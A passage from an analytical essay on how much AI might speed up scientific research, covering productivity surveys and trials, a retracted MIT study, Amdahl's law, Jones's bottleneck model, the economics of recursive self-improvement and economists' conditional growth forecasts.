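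A larger sample drawn in the same way would still cover only people who apply for ChatGPT. OpenAI says that 20,000 researchers have joined since July, and surveying all of them would give a very precise answer about that group alone. A better study would pick scientists at random, offer half of them access, and compare the two halves a year later. OpenAI could run this experiment at little extra cost if it awarded its next 50,000 places by lottery instead of first come, first served, as it now plans.

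All three people who wrote the report work for OpenAI, one of them as a paid contractor, and it has not been peer reviewed. It does include some results that are awkward for the company. About 45% of respondents said that having to check or correct ChatGPT's answers limited its value. Asked what held back their research, 51.8% chose a lack of time or staff, 43.8% chose funding and 25.5% chose difficulty in validating or reproducing results. Those answers leave some room for optimism, because AI might well relieve a shortage of staff.

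### Feeling faster and being faster

Even a representative survey would measure only what scientists believe. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026), a Chinese account of *Nature*'s coverage of the OpenAI report, quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the reported gains. He argues that people are bad at judging their own productivity and that AI enthusiasts are worse at it than most.

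The best evidence for his view comes from software development. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in open-source projects that most of them had worked on for years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers estimated the effect of AI before and after the trial, and METR compared these estimates with the time the tasks took. METR started a second trial later that year, when the tools were better.

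| | Change in time with AI | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the first trial | 24% less | 1.3x |
| Programmers' estimate after the first trial | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured, first trial | 19% more | 0.84x |
| Measured, second trial, returning programmers | 18% less | 1.2x |
| Measured, second trial, new programmers | 4% less | 1.04x |

In the first trial, AI slowed the programmers down, but afterward they believed it had sped them up. With only 16 programmers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time). The gap between their belief and the measured result is still too large to be due to chance. One plausible reason for the gap is that waiting for AI and correcting its code feels like less effort than writing code, and people mistake less effort for less time.

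The results don't mean that AI slows down programmers today, because METR chose people who knew their projects extremely well and so had the least to gain, and the models they used are now old. The second trial suggests a speedup, but neither of its estimates rules out zero. METR warned that these estimates were unreliable because 30% to 50% of the programmers admitted holding back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. Those are presumably the tasks where AI helps most, so the true speedup was probably larger than the measured one. This kind of selection makes trials underestimate the speedup, whereas surveys overestimate it because they tend to attract the people whom AI helps most.

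Forecasters may need to discount the speedups that scientists report. The programmers in the first trial overestimated their speedup factor by about half. If OpenAI's respondents did the same, their reported 1.9x speedup would really be about 1.3x. This calculation illustrates how large the error could be, but it isn't reliable enough to use as a correction. The error may be smaller for tasks where AI's help is obvious, such as writing code in a language the scientist doesn't know.

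The 1.9x figure could also mislead even if every respondent judged the time correctly. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, between February and April. The survey was meant to measure how much more *value* they created with AI, rather than *speed*, meaning how long the same tasks would have taken without it. The two can differ when AI changes which tasks people do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data that would have taken her far longer by hand, but she would never have built it without AI.

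Suppose she spends 30 hours a week on work that AI does not affect, and 10 hours on extras like the dashboard that would have taken 50 hours without AI. The week's work would have taken 80 hours without AI instead of 40, so her speedup factor is 2x. But if she would otherwise have spent those 10 hours on something almost as useful, AI has barely increased the value of her work. OpenAI asked about speed, so its 1.9x includes tasks that scientists now do only because AI makes them quick.

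### The trial that MIT disowned

Forecasters would most like to have a randomised trial with scientists that follows the effect of AI through to discoveries and products, and for about six months many people thought they had one.

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an MIT doctoral student in economics, released a paper about the research lab of a large US materials company. He reported that the company had introduced an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in randomly timed waves, which let him compare those who had it with those still waiting. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more prototypes of new products. He also reported that the best scientists gained most, and that 82% of the scientists became less satisfied with their work because AI had taken over the creative part.

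The paper spread quickly. *The Wall Street Journal* covered it, and Asia Business Daily's *Scientists Working with AI Say "Only the Fun Parts Were Taken Over by Robots"* reported the story to Korean readers. *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), a Google DeepMind essay urging governments to back AI for science, linked to the paper within weeks. Two of MIT's best-known economists praised it, including Daron Acemoglu, whose own forecasts for AI are modest.

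In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised doubts about the paper with the two economists, who passed them on to MIT. That May, after a confidential review, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the site where Toner-Rodgers had posted it and from the journal considering it. By then he had left the university. MIT cited student privacy and did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders still don't know exactly what was wrong.

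The paper was easy to believe because it offered exactly the measurement that was missing. Optimists could cite the 44%, while people worried about inequality or the loss of meaningful work could cite its other findings. The results were also plausible, which made them less likely to attract scrutiny. But it was reasonable from the first day to treat the paper as a promising lead, because outsiders could not inspect the data and did not know for certain which company they came from, and no other study had found anything similar.

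The withdrawal leaves us with the evidence we had before the paper appeared, and it does not show that AI fails to help materials scientists. Undoing the paper's influence can be hard, because people can keep using a number in their forecasts after they have forgotten its source. Anyone who became more optimistic in late 2024 might ask how much of the change came from this paper, directly or through articles that cited it.

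The company surveys deserve some of the same caution, because outsiders can't read the chat logs and haven't replicated either study. There's no reason to doubt that Google and OpenAI surveyed the people they say they did.

### AI research and mathematics

If AI speeds up any science, it should speed up AI companies' own research. Their researchers get new models first, know how to use them, and do almost all their work on computers.

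In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic has also said it does not see a sustained twofold acceleration.

These two claims are compatible because the index describes who does the work, and the second statement is about how fast the work goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and didn't help with the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because the remaining 74% would take as long as before. In reality, Claude takes time to do its share and presumably helps with the rest too. Some of the remaining time is spent waiting for computers to train and test models, which more capable researchers can't skip.

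Both claims come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led. Those ratings could be too generous, or could reflect how long and busy a session was rather than how important it was. The statement about acceleration is in some ways more credible, since a company that forecasts a compressed century has no obvious commercial reason to play down its own speedup. But it only excludes a lasting speedup of 2x or more, so it is consistent with anything from no speedup to 1.9x.

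If AI had not doubled the pace of research in the most favourable setting, it probably had not done so in a typical biology laboratory either. This gives forecasters a rough upper limit on AI's recent effect on the pace of research. The limit may not last, because the share of work led by Claude rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

Mathematics is the other favourable case, because a mathematician needs no laboratory and a computer can check the result. A month after its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. One contains a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize Problem. Many came with proofs in Lean, so people need to check only the formal statements. The others had only a written argument at release, and OpenAI warned that these could contain errors.

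The count of 722 manuscripts measures output, so as evidence of speed it has the usual weaknesses of paper counts. It does not show how many of the results matter, or how many would have been proved by mathematicians within a year or two anyway. Checking will also take time. If each manuscript took a specialist a week, one person would need about 14 years to check them all, although Lean should shorten that considerably.

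Even so, AI has almost certainly sped up the discovery of important theorems this year. The Navier–Stokes problem had been on the prize list for 26 years, and nobody seems to have been about to solve it in the same way without AI. Whether the speedup is 1.2x or 5x depends on how fast discovery would have been without AI, and nobody wrote down an estimate of that in advance.

### Faster tasks, slower evidence

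OpenAI's respondents seem to have reasoned from faster tasks to faster science. When Liao and colleagues asked why they expected AI to speed up discovery, respondents most often said that it would let them complete research tasks faster. Their estimates also fit this reasoning, since a 1.9x speedup applied to a whole ten-year wait would save 4.7 years, which is in the middle of the most popular range of answers.

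That inference fails because steps that AI does not speed up limit the overall speedup, as Liao and colleagues themselves point out. Scientists may also spend the time they save on checking, or on projects that add little. Rival laboratories may use the same tools to reach the same result, so each works faster but the field gains only one discovery. A forecaster who starts from task speedups therefore needs a separate argument about how much of the gain remains at each later stage.

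AI's lack of visible effect on the speed of science so far doesn't show that it won't have one later, partly because the effects take years to appear. Drug development now takes about 12 years, so a drug candidate that AI helped to choose in 2026 would reach patients in about 2038. The number of new drugs approved in 2030 will therefore be almost no help in judging the AI models of 2026.

Small effects are also hard to detect. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 37 new drugs in 2022 and 55 in 2023, with no change in technology that could explain the difference. If AI raised the number by 16%, in line with the time savings in Google's survey, the increase would be indistinguishable from ordinary year-to-year variation. AI models also keep changing, so a trial that finds no benefit is evidence about the models it tested, which are usually a year or more out of date when the results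 appear.

But sceptics are right to object if optimists use these delays to excuse every disappointing result. Optimists can avoid this by saying beforehand where an effect should show up first. If AI is improving the early stages of drug research, more candidates should enter human trials, or a larger share should succeed there, years before approvals rise. Computational fields should show gains sooner than fields that depend on animals or patients. If neither had happened by the early 2030s, that would be strong evidence against a compressed century, even if most of the drugs were still in development.

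## How high the ceiling on research speed could be

That evidence will take years to arrive, but arithmetic can already narrow the possibilities. The maximum speedup depends on the share of research time spent on steps that AI can't speed up. Nobody knows how large that share is, or whether it will stay the same once AI starts to change how people do research.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, and AI can help with 40 of them, such as those spent reading, coding and analyzing data. If AI makes this work 90 times faster, it takes less than half a week. The other 60 weeks don't change, so the project takes about 60.4 weeks, a speedup of about 1.65x (100/60.4).

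To generalise, call the share of the time that AI can speed up f, and call the number of times faster that this share goes S. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, the part AI can't help with still takes 1 − f, and the rest now takes f/S. The speedup factor is the old time divided by the new:

speedup factor = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

As AI improves, f/S shrinks towards zero, but 1 − f stays put. The speedup factor can therefore never exceed

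ceiling = 1 / (1 − f)

This is Amdahl's law. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer helps only with the part of a program that the processors can share. The table applies it to research:

| Share AI can speed up (f) | That share goes 10 times faster | That share goes 90 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6x | 1.65x | 1.67x |
| 0.7 | 2.7x | 3.2x | 3.3x |
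| 0.9 | 5.3x | 9.1x | 10x |
| 0.99 | 9.2x | 48x | 100x |

When f is 0.4, an infinitely fast AI would finish the 100-week project only about three days sooner than one that is 90 times faster. When f is 0.9, the project can go at most ten times faster. The ceiling rises steeply as f approaches 1, so the difference between 0.9 and 0.99 matters far more than the difference between 0.4 and 0.7.

f is a share of *elapsed time*, so if cells take three weeks to grow, they count for three weeks, even if the biologist spends only an hour on them. Surveys that ask scientists how many working hours they save therefore can't measure f. The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If a student writes the analysis code while the cells grow, writing it instantly would save no time.

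### Jones's model

Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs the same experiments as before. But a laboratory that can analyse far more possible molecules on a computer may not need to test as many of them. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a model that allows for this. It has three main quantities:

- γ (gamma) is the *automated share*, the fraction of research tasks that AI or other machines can do.
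- M is how productive machines are at those tasks.
- θ (theta) is the strength of the bottlenecks. It is always below zero, and a more negative value means stricter bottlenecks.

θ determines how output on the separate tasks combines into progress. With the strictest bottlenecks, when θ is minus infinity, progress depends entirely on the task with the least output, like a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. When θ is −1, progress is the harmonic mean of the outputs, so plenty of one thing can make up for a little of another. Jones gives the example of two equally important tasks that both start with an output of 1. If the output of one explodes, the harmonic mean rises from 1 to 2 and then stops. With the strictest bottlenecks it would stay at 1.

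Jones then supposes that a laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it between tasks in the way that produces the most progress. His Proposition 1 gives the result. With everything that AI does not change gathered into a constant K, it is:

progress per dollar = K / [γ(μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Here μ is the price of machines, w is the wage of researchers and H is their productivity. A unit of a task therefore costs μ/M if a machine does it and w/H if a person does.

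The ceiling follows in two steps. As M grows without limit, μ/M falls to zero and the machine term vanishes, which leaves (1 − γ)^(1/b) × w/H under the fraction. If people did everything, γ would be zero and only w/H would be left there. Dividing one rate of progress by the other, and using the fact that 1/b equals 1 − 1/θ, gives:

ceiling relative to all-human research = (1 − γ)^−(1 − 1/θ)

If machines can do 90% of tasks, the ceiling is 10x with the strictest bottlenecks, where 1/θ is zero and the formula reduces to 1/(1 − γ). When θ is −1, the exponent on 1 − γ is −2 and the ceiling is 100x.

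The gap between 10x and 100x comes from reallocating the money that automation saves. When θ is −1, unlimited machine work on 90% of tasks raises progress tenfold if people do the same amount of work as before on the other 10%. Jones points out that this calculation uses the same harmonic mean as Amdahl's law. But the laboratory no longer has to pay people for the automated tasks. If it spends the savings on the remaining 10%, those tasks get ten times as much work, which multiplies progress by ten again. With the strictest bottlenecks, unlimited machine work alone doesn't speed up progress, and the only gain comes from reallocating the money.

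A higher ceiling is also harder to reach. The following table shows the gain over all-human research when machines can do 90% of tasks:

| Machines' cost advantage over people | Strictest bottlenecks | θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times cheaper | 5.3x | 6.8x |
| 100 times cheaper | 9.2x | 28x |
| 10,000 times cheaper | 10x | 84x |
| No limit | 10x | 100x |

### Checking the formula against Jones's figures

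Jones's own examples look different, because he compares future research with today's, in which machines already do a lot. He supposes that machines now do half of research tasks and account for a third of spending. When θ is −1, these numbers imply that machines do their tasks at a quarter of what people would cost, and that today's research makes 1.78 times as much progress per dollar as all-human research would. Dividing the all-human ceiling by 1.78 should therefore give Jones's results, and it does:

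| Share of today's human tasks that AI takes over | Share of all tasks left to people | Ceiling relative to all-human research | Ceiling relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 4x | 2.25x |
| 25% | 37.5% | 7.1x | 4x |
| 90% | 5% | 400x | 225x |

Today's research is the better baseline for a speedup factor. Without AI, scientists would still have microscopes and ordinary computers, so a ceiling calculated from an all-human baseline counts gains already made with such machines as gains from AI.

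The inputs are somewhat doubtful. The one-third share of spending comes from US and OECD statistics, but it includes buildings, materials and equipment that AI can't replace. Jones calculates that if AI could do only half of the non-labour tasks, and people still did all the labour tasks, infinitely capable AI would speed up progress by 1.44x instead of 2.25x. His assumption that machines do half of all tasks is only illustrative.

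The best evidence for θ is a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated it separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It was below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. But they studied variation in the people doing the research, so the result might not carry over to machines. Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence against weak bottlenecks, but we can't use it to determine whether θ is −1 or −10.

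The most useful result for a forecaster is that, when θ is −1, research can become ten times faster than today only if AI takes over about half of the tasks that people now do, however capable it is. Jones calculates that machines must also become about 100 times more productive than they are now if AI takes over 60% of those tasks, or about 10 times more productive if it takes over 80%. Someone who doubts that AI can do most of the work in a laboratory therefore has little reason to change their mind when a new model is much better at the tasks AI already does.

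Jones's multiples also describe the initial jump in the rate of progress. If ideas get harder to find as a field advances, some of the gain will fade, and he thinks this is likely for outcomes such as economic growth and computer chips. A forecast for a whole decade should allow for this fading.

### Faster or cheaper

Amdahl's law and Jones's model can give very different results for the same research, because the first measures how long the work takes and the second measures progress per dollar.

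In a hypothetical ten-year study, design and data analysis take one year and 90% of the money. The researchers spend the other nine years waiting to see how the patients fare. If AI makes the design and analysis instant and free, the study takes nine years instead of ten, a speedup of 1.1x. But it also costs a tenth as much, so the same budget pays for ten studies at once. Progress per dollar rises 10x, though the extra results still take nine years to arrive.

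Running ten studies at once is as good as running ten in a row only if they don't build on each other. A laboratory that runs ten independent studies at a time produces a century of results in nine years, but if each study needs the results of the one before, the laboratory has to run them in sequence and the century takes 90 years. A forecast of a century of results in a decade therefore depends heavily on how long the chains of dependent discoveries are in biology, which can't be determined from either formula.

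*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) uses a similar argument to explain why Amodei expects the compression to take 5 to 10 years rather than 5 to 10 months. AI agents can work on routine problems in parallel, but the insights that connect those problems have to come one after another. Liang's model is deliberately simple and assumes that a fixed share of decisions will need human judgement, so it is more useful for explaining why there is a delay than for predicting how long it will be.

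Money can shorten some waits, for example by letting a company recruit patients at 200 hospitals instead of 50. But Jones assumes that prices don't change with demand, which is reasonable for one laboratory but less so for a whole field. If all drug companies spent their savings on trials, they would compete for the same doctors and patients and drive up the price of trials.

### A clinical trial and a proof

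Narasimhan's and Knudsen's figures gave a ceiling of 2.4x for a drug candidate. The five-year trial is the only part of the 12 years that can't go faster, so f in Amdahl's law is 7/12, or 0.58. Narasimhan's own forecast of seven or eight years implies that AI would do the other seven years of work in two or three, only 2.3 to 3.5 times faster. Even if AI did that work 90 times faster, the process would still take just over five years. Liang makes the same point by imagining an AI agent that designs the perfect drug in seconds.

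For a proof, the ceiling depends mostly on what counts as finishing. Suppose mathematicians would need ten years to find a proof without AI, and AI could find it instantly. The remaining time is whatever people then need to accept it:

| What counts as finished | Time that AI can't shorten | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| A Lean check, and experts certify the formal statement | One day | About 3,650x |
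| Several outside mathematicians can explain the proof | One year, say | 11x |
| The proof meets the Clay Institute's conditions | At least two years | At most 6x |

The one-day figure comes from the specialists reportedly certifying the Riemann proof the day after its release. They may have started earlier, but even if certification took a month, the ceiling would be about 120x.

Jones also expects the effect to vary by field. He thinks superintelligent AI could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, but perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large share of it. A figure for science as a whole has to average across fields, and the slow ones may count for more than their share. People depend on many organs at once, so a cure for every cancer would lengthen lives much less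 if research on heart disease and dementia continued at the old pace. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck" because progress is held back within each field and again when the fields combine.

### Routes around the slow steps

All of these calculations treat f as fixed. The main objection, which Amodei made in "Machines of Loving Grace", is that capable AI would change it. He expected slow steps to limit AI at first, and AI to find ways around more of them over time.

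Slow steps in research have been shortened before. Determining a protein's shape in a laboratory could take months or years, and AlphaFold now predicts many shapes in minutes. Regulators approve blood-pressure drugs because they lower blood pressure, without waiting to see whether they prevent strokes. If a similar marker could replace most of the follow-up in Knudsen's example, cutting the trial from five years to two, the ceiling would rise from 2.4x to 6x.

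More effective drugs would also need shorter trials. A heart drug trial has to run until enough patients have had heart attacks to show a difference between the groups. By the standard formula for such trials, a drug that halves the risk needs only about a fortieth as many heart attacks as one that cuts it by 10%. AI could therefore shorten trials by designing much more effective drugs, even if researchers ran the trials the same way they do now.

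The reply is that new bottlenecks appear. Jones notes that new tools can create new work for people. He cites the economist Bronwyn Hall, who observes that computers transformed key tasks in particle physics while people kept doing a large share of the important ones. He also thinks that AlphaFold, despite its success with proteins, does little by itself to speed up the wider work of designing drugs. The growing backlog of untested hypotheses may be another new bottleneck.

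In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that forecasts of a rapid takeoff in the intelligence of self-improving AI rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth. According to a *Summary* of the paper, one of his reasons is that no process can run faster than its slowest component, so a single bottleneck could stop the takeoff. "Stop" seems too strong for science, since a field with one slow step can still move several times faster than before.

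Shortcuts can also fail. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. Then a trial found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than those on a placebo. Researchers have to run a long trial at least once to show that improving a marker, such as irregular heartbeats, also helps patients, and again when a new type of drug works differently. Validating the marker then becomes the slow step, and it may be a long time before anyone can skip it.

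When the ceiling is high, adding even a small step can lower it a lot. Suppose AI finds a way around half of the slow work in a field where f is 0.9. Then f rises to 0.95 and the ceiling doubles to 20x. But if the new method needs an extra check that takes 3% of the original total time, f falls to 0.92 and the ceiling to 12.5x.

I think the objection is stronger where a step is slow because of ignorance or custom, as with many failed experiments and much paperwork. It is weaker where researchers need to see what happens over time. Finding out whether a drug is safe after ten years of use takes ten years, unless a model of the human body becomes good enough for regulators to accept its predictions. That model would also need to be tested against results from patients.

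### Not knowing the ceiling

A forecaster who doesn't know f can still choose a plausible range for it and work out what follows. Suppose she thinks f is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.99. Nobody has measured this range. It reflects the view that AI will speed up most of research but that some part of it will remain slow.

The ceiling then runs from 1/0.30, or 3.3x, to 1/0.01, or 100x. Half of the probability lies below the midpoint of the range, 0.845, so the median ceiling is 1/0.155, or 6.5x. The mean is much higher. Averaging 1/(1 − f) over the range gives:

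mean ceiling = ln(0.30/0.01) / 0.29 = 11.7x

The chances of reaching various levels are:

| Ceiling above | Probability |
|---|---|
| 5x | 66% |
| 10x | 31% |
| 20x | 14% |
| 50x | 3% |

The distribution has a long upper tail because equal steps in f produce ever larger steps in the ceiling. Increasing f from 0.70 to 0.71 raises the ceiling by about 0.1x, while increasing it from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the ceiling from 50x to 100x. The top tenth of the range for f contributes 40% of the mean ceiling. As a result, there's a 74% chance that the true ceiling is below the mean.

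The mean also depends on exactly where the range for f ends, a choice nobody could defend. If the range ends at 0.999 instead of 0.99, the median only rises from 6.5x to 6.6x, but the mean rises from 11.7x to 19x. If it ends at 1, the mean is infinite. Two people who report expected ceilings of 11.7x and 19x may therefore hold almost the same beliefs.

Which figure to use depends on the question. A patient waiting for a discovery that would take ten years without AI cares about the average wait. At the ceiling, that wait is 10 × 0.155 = 1.55 years, a speedup of 6.5x. A science funder estimating how many discoveries to expect each year needs the average speedup, which is 11.7x. Quoting one figure without saying which average it uses can make the forecast look nearly twice as large.

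Spreading the probability evenly over f is also a choice. It may look like a neutral way to express ignorance, but a forecaster could just as well spread it evenly over the ceiling itself, or over the ceiling's logarithm, so that doubling from 5x to 10x is as likely as doubling from 40x to 80x. The range from 3.3x to 100x stays the same, but the answers change a great deal:

| Spread evenly over | Median ceiling | Mean ceiling |
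|---|---|---|
| f | 6.5x | 11.7x |
| The logarithm of the ceiling | 18x | 28x |
| The ceiling | 52x | 52x |

Spreading it over f seems the most sensible of these, because f is a property of research that people can investigate step by step. A drug developer may have a view on whether 10% or 20% of a project will stay slow, but few people know directly whether the ceiling is 40x or 80x.

The choice of model adds further uncertainty. If the same range applies to the automated share in Jones's model, with θ at −1, the ceiling on progress per dollar ranges from 11x to 10,000x relative to all-human research, with a median of 42x and a mean of 333x. The mean is not a credible forecast, because a small chance of near-complete automation raises it far above any likely value.

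Uncertainty about the ceiling matters less while AI is still far below it. If AI makes its share of the work ten times faster, the same range for f gives an overall speedup of 2.7x to 9.2x.

### When AI speeds up AI research

AI could get close to the ceiling quickly if it became good at improving AI. On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, warned that automating AI research could start an "intelligence explosion" that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their reasoning. Only a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI. Automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because millions of copies of AI systems can run at once. Those copies could then help build better successors.

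The 22 researchers think preliminary evidence suggests that this loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), which credits Axios, reports their caveat that these obstacles, or a shortage of hardware, could slow or prevent the process.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to work out how strong the loop would have to be. They ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating without any more researchers or computer chips. The answer depends on three links:

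1. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient, so that a model of a given ability needs less computing power to train.
2. More efficient algorithms produce more capable AI.
3. More capable AI adds to research effort.

Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the result for a 1% change in the cause. Multiplying the three gives the strength of the loop. If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to a proportionally larger one and the acceleration sustains itself. If it is below 1, the boost fades.

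Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They estimate that the first elasticity is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They also estimate that raising the index by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

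Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

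The 9% is probably too high as an average, because it relies on people's estimates of their own productivity. It also mixes models, since the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview. If the true gain was twofold, the figure falls to about 4%. But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of them called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 22 researchers likewise warn that an explosion could happen, not that one has begun. AI researchers are divided. In the 25 interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), academics were more sceptical than people at the leading companies.

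Besides the wait for computers to test ideas, the loop could slow because some algorithmic improvements pay off only in larger training runs, and because AI may improve some parts of the process much more than others. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' examples, training a model requires two procedures, each of which uses compute, and AI can improve only one of them. However little compute that one comes to need, the other needs as much as before, which is Amdahl's law again. They expect such limits to produce "growth spurts" that stall until AI gets better at the part that lags. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare today's AI agents to robots that help pick apples but so far reach only the low-hanging fruit.

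Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that capability can't reach infinity in a finite time if each round of improvement takes a fixed time, even if the gains grow from one round to the next. If training and testing a new model always took three months, there could be at most 40 generations in a decade. Progress could still be enormous, but an explosion in the strict sense requires the rounds to keep getting shorter.

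Even an intelligence explosion would speed up other sciences less than the name suggests. In a field where f is 0.9, AI that does its share of the work 90 times faster gives an overall speedup of 9.1x. Making that AI another hundred times faster raises the speedup only to 9.99x. The explosion would matter much more if it increased f, for example by producing robots to run experiments, or simulations to replace them. It would also let fields approach the ceiling sooner.

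AI could become superhuman at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues consider this "narrow" acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect most of the gains in areas where computers can check the answers. Mathematics could then change within months, while a five-year drug trial begun at the same time would still take about five years.

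## Finding out what the experts disagree about

Two people can accept the same arithmetic about ceilings and feedback loops and still give very different forecasts for science. It helps to know where their reasoning diverges before deciding whom to believe. They may mean different things by "faster science", or they may disagree about how capable AI will become or how much a given capability would speed up research. They may also differ in how readily they believe that anything will change dramatically.

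Differences in definition are the easiest to check. If two experts answer the same question under the same resolution criteria and the gap between their forecasts disappears, they disagreed only about definitions. Separating disagreement about AI's capabilities from disagreement about their effect on science takes some arithmetic.

### Splitting a gap between two forecasts

Suppose Ana and Ben both give a 20% chance to very capable AI by 2035, and both expect a speedup factor of 1.2x without it. With it, Ana expects 10x and Ben expects 2x. Their expected speedups weight each outcome by its probability:

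Ana: 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 2.96x

Ben: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.36x

Ana and Ben already agree about the pace of AI progress, so they could argue about it for years without bringing their forecasts any closer. If Ben saw impressive new models and raised his probability of very capable AI from 20% to 40%, his expected speedup would rise only to 1.52x. Even if he became certain of very capable AI, he would expect just 2x. Ana would do better to ask him which steps in research he thinks AI can't speed up.

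The gap also looks smaller to someone waiting for a particular discovery. If the discovery would take ten years without AI, Ana expects to wait 6.9 years on average and Ben expects to wait 7.7.

Now suppose they disagree about capability as well, with Ana at 50% and Ben at 10%. The table shows the expected speedup for each combination of their views:

| | Very capable AI brings 2x (Ben) | Very capable AI brings 10x (Ana) |
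|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of it (Ben) | 1.28x | 2.08x |
| 50% chance of it (Ana) | 1.6x | 5.6x |

Ana's forecast is 5.6x and Ben's is 1.28x, a gap of 4.32. If Ben first adopts Ana's 50% chance of very capable AI, his forecast rises by 0.32, so capability seems to explain 7% of the gap. If he first adopts her 10x speedup from such AI, then adopting her 50% raises his forecast by 3.52, and capability seems to explain 81%. Neither order is the correct one, and the results differ because the chance of very capable AI affects a forecast more when the forecaster expects that AI to speed up research more.

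### What economists expect from rapid AI progress

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate AI's capabilities from their effect on the US economy. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 who work on policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. They had contacted 4,866 experts, so those who finished were a small and presumably unusually interested minority. Only two of the economists came from the pool of well-known people, such as Nobel laureates, that the researchers also invited.

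The survey described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

- *Slow*: AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- *Moderate*: AI is a collaborator. It runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells and handles almost all programming jobs that take five days.
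- *Rapid*: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can shrink research projects from years to months or even days.

These scenarios describe what AI could do as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Respondents gave each scenario a probability, then forecast the economy twice, once given everything they believed and once assuming a particular scenario had come true. The second kind, a conditional forecast, separates how a person thinks AI capabilities would affect the economy from how likely they think those capabilities are.

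| Median answer | Chance of rapid scenario | GDP growth to 2030, overall | GDP growth to 2030, if rapid | GDP growth in late 2040s, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 15% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 19% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. They thought AI would more likely than not advance a long way by 2030, but they expected the economy to grow at 2.5% a year, barely above the recent 2.4%. Even with rapid progress, they expected growth only close to the roughly 4% a year that the US averaged between 1951 and 1973.

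They did expect rapid progress to have large effects elsewhere. The share of adults who work or look for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth, up from 71%.

The economists' written reasons were mostly about delay. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and the time needed to build power plants and data centres.

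### Most of the variation is doubt

To find out why the forecasts differed, Karger and colleagues asked for ranges as well as best guesses. The median economist gave growth to 2030 a 10% chance of falling below 1% and a 10% chance of exceeding 4%. The researchers fitted one bell curve to each economist's overall growth forecast and another to the forecast for rapid progress. From these curves and the economist's probability of rapid progress, they worked out the growth that economist must expect if progress is slow or moderate, which they treated as a single scenario.

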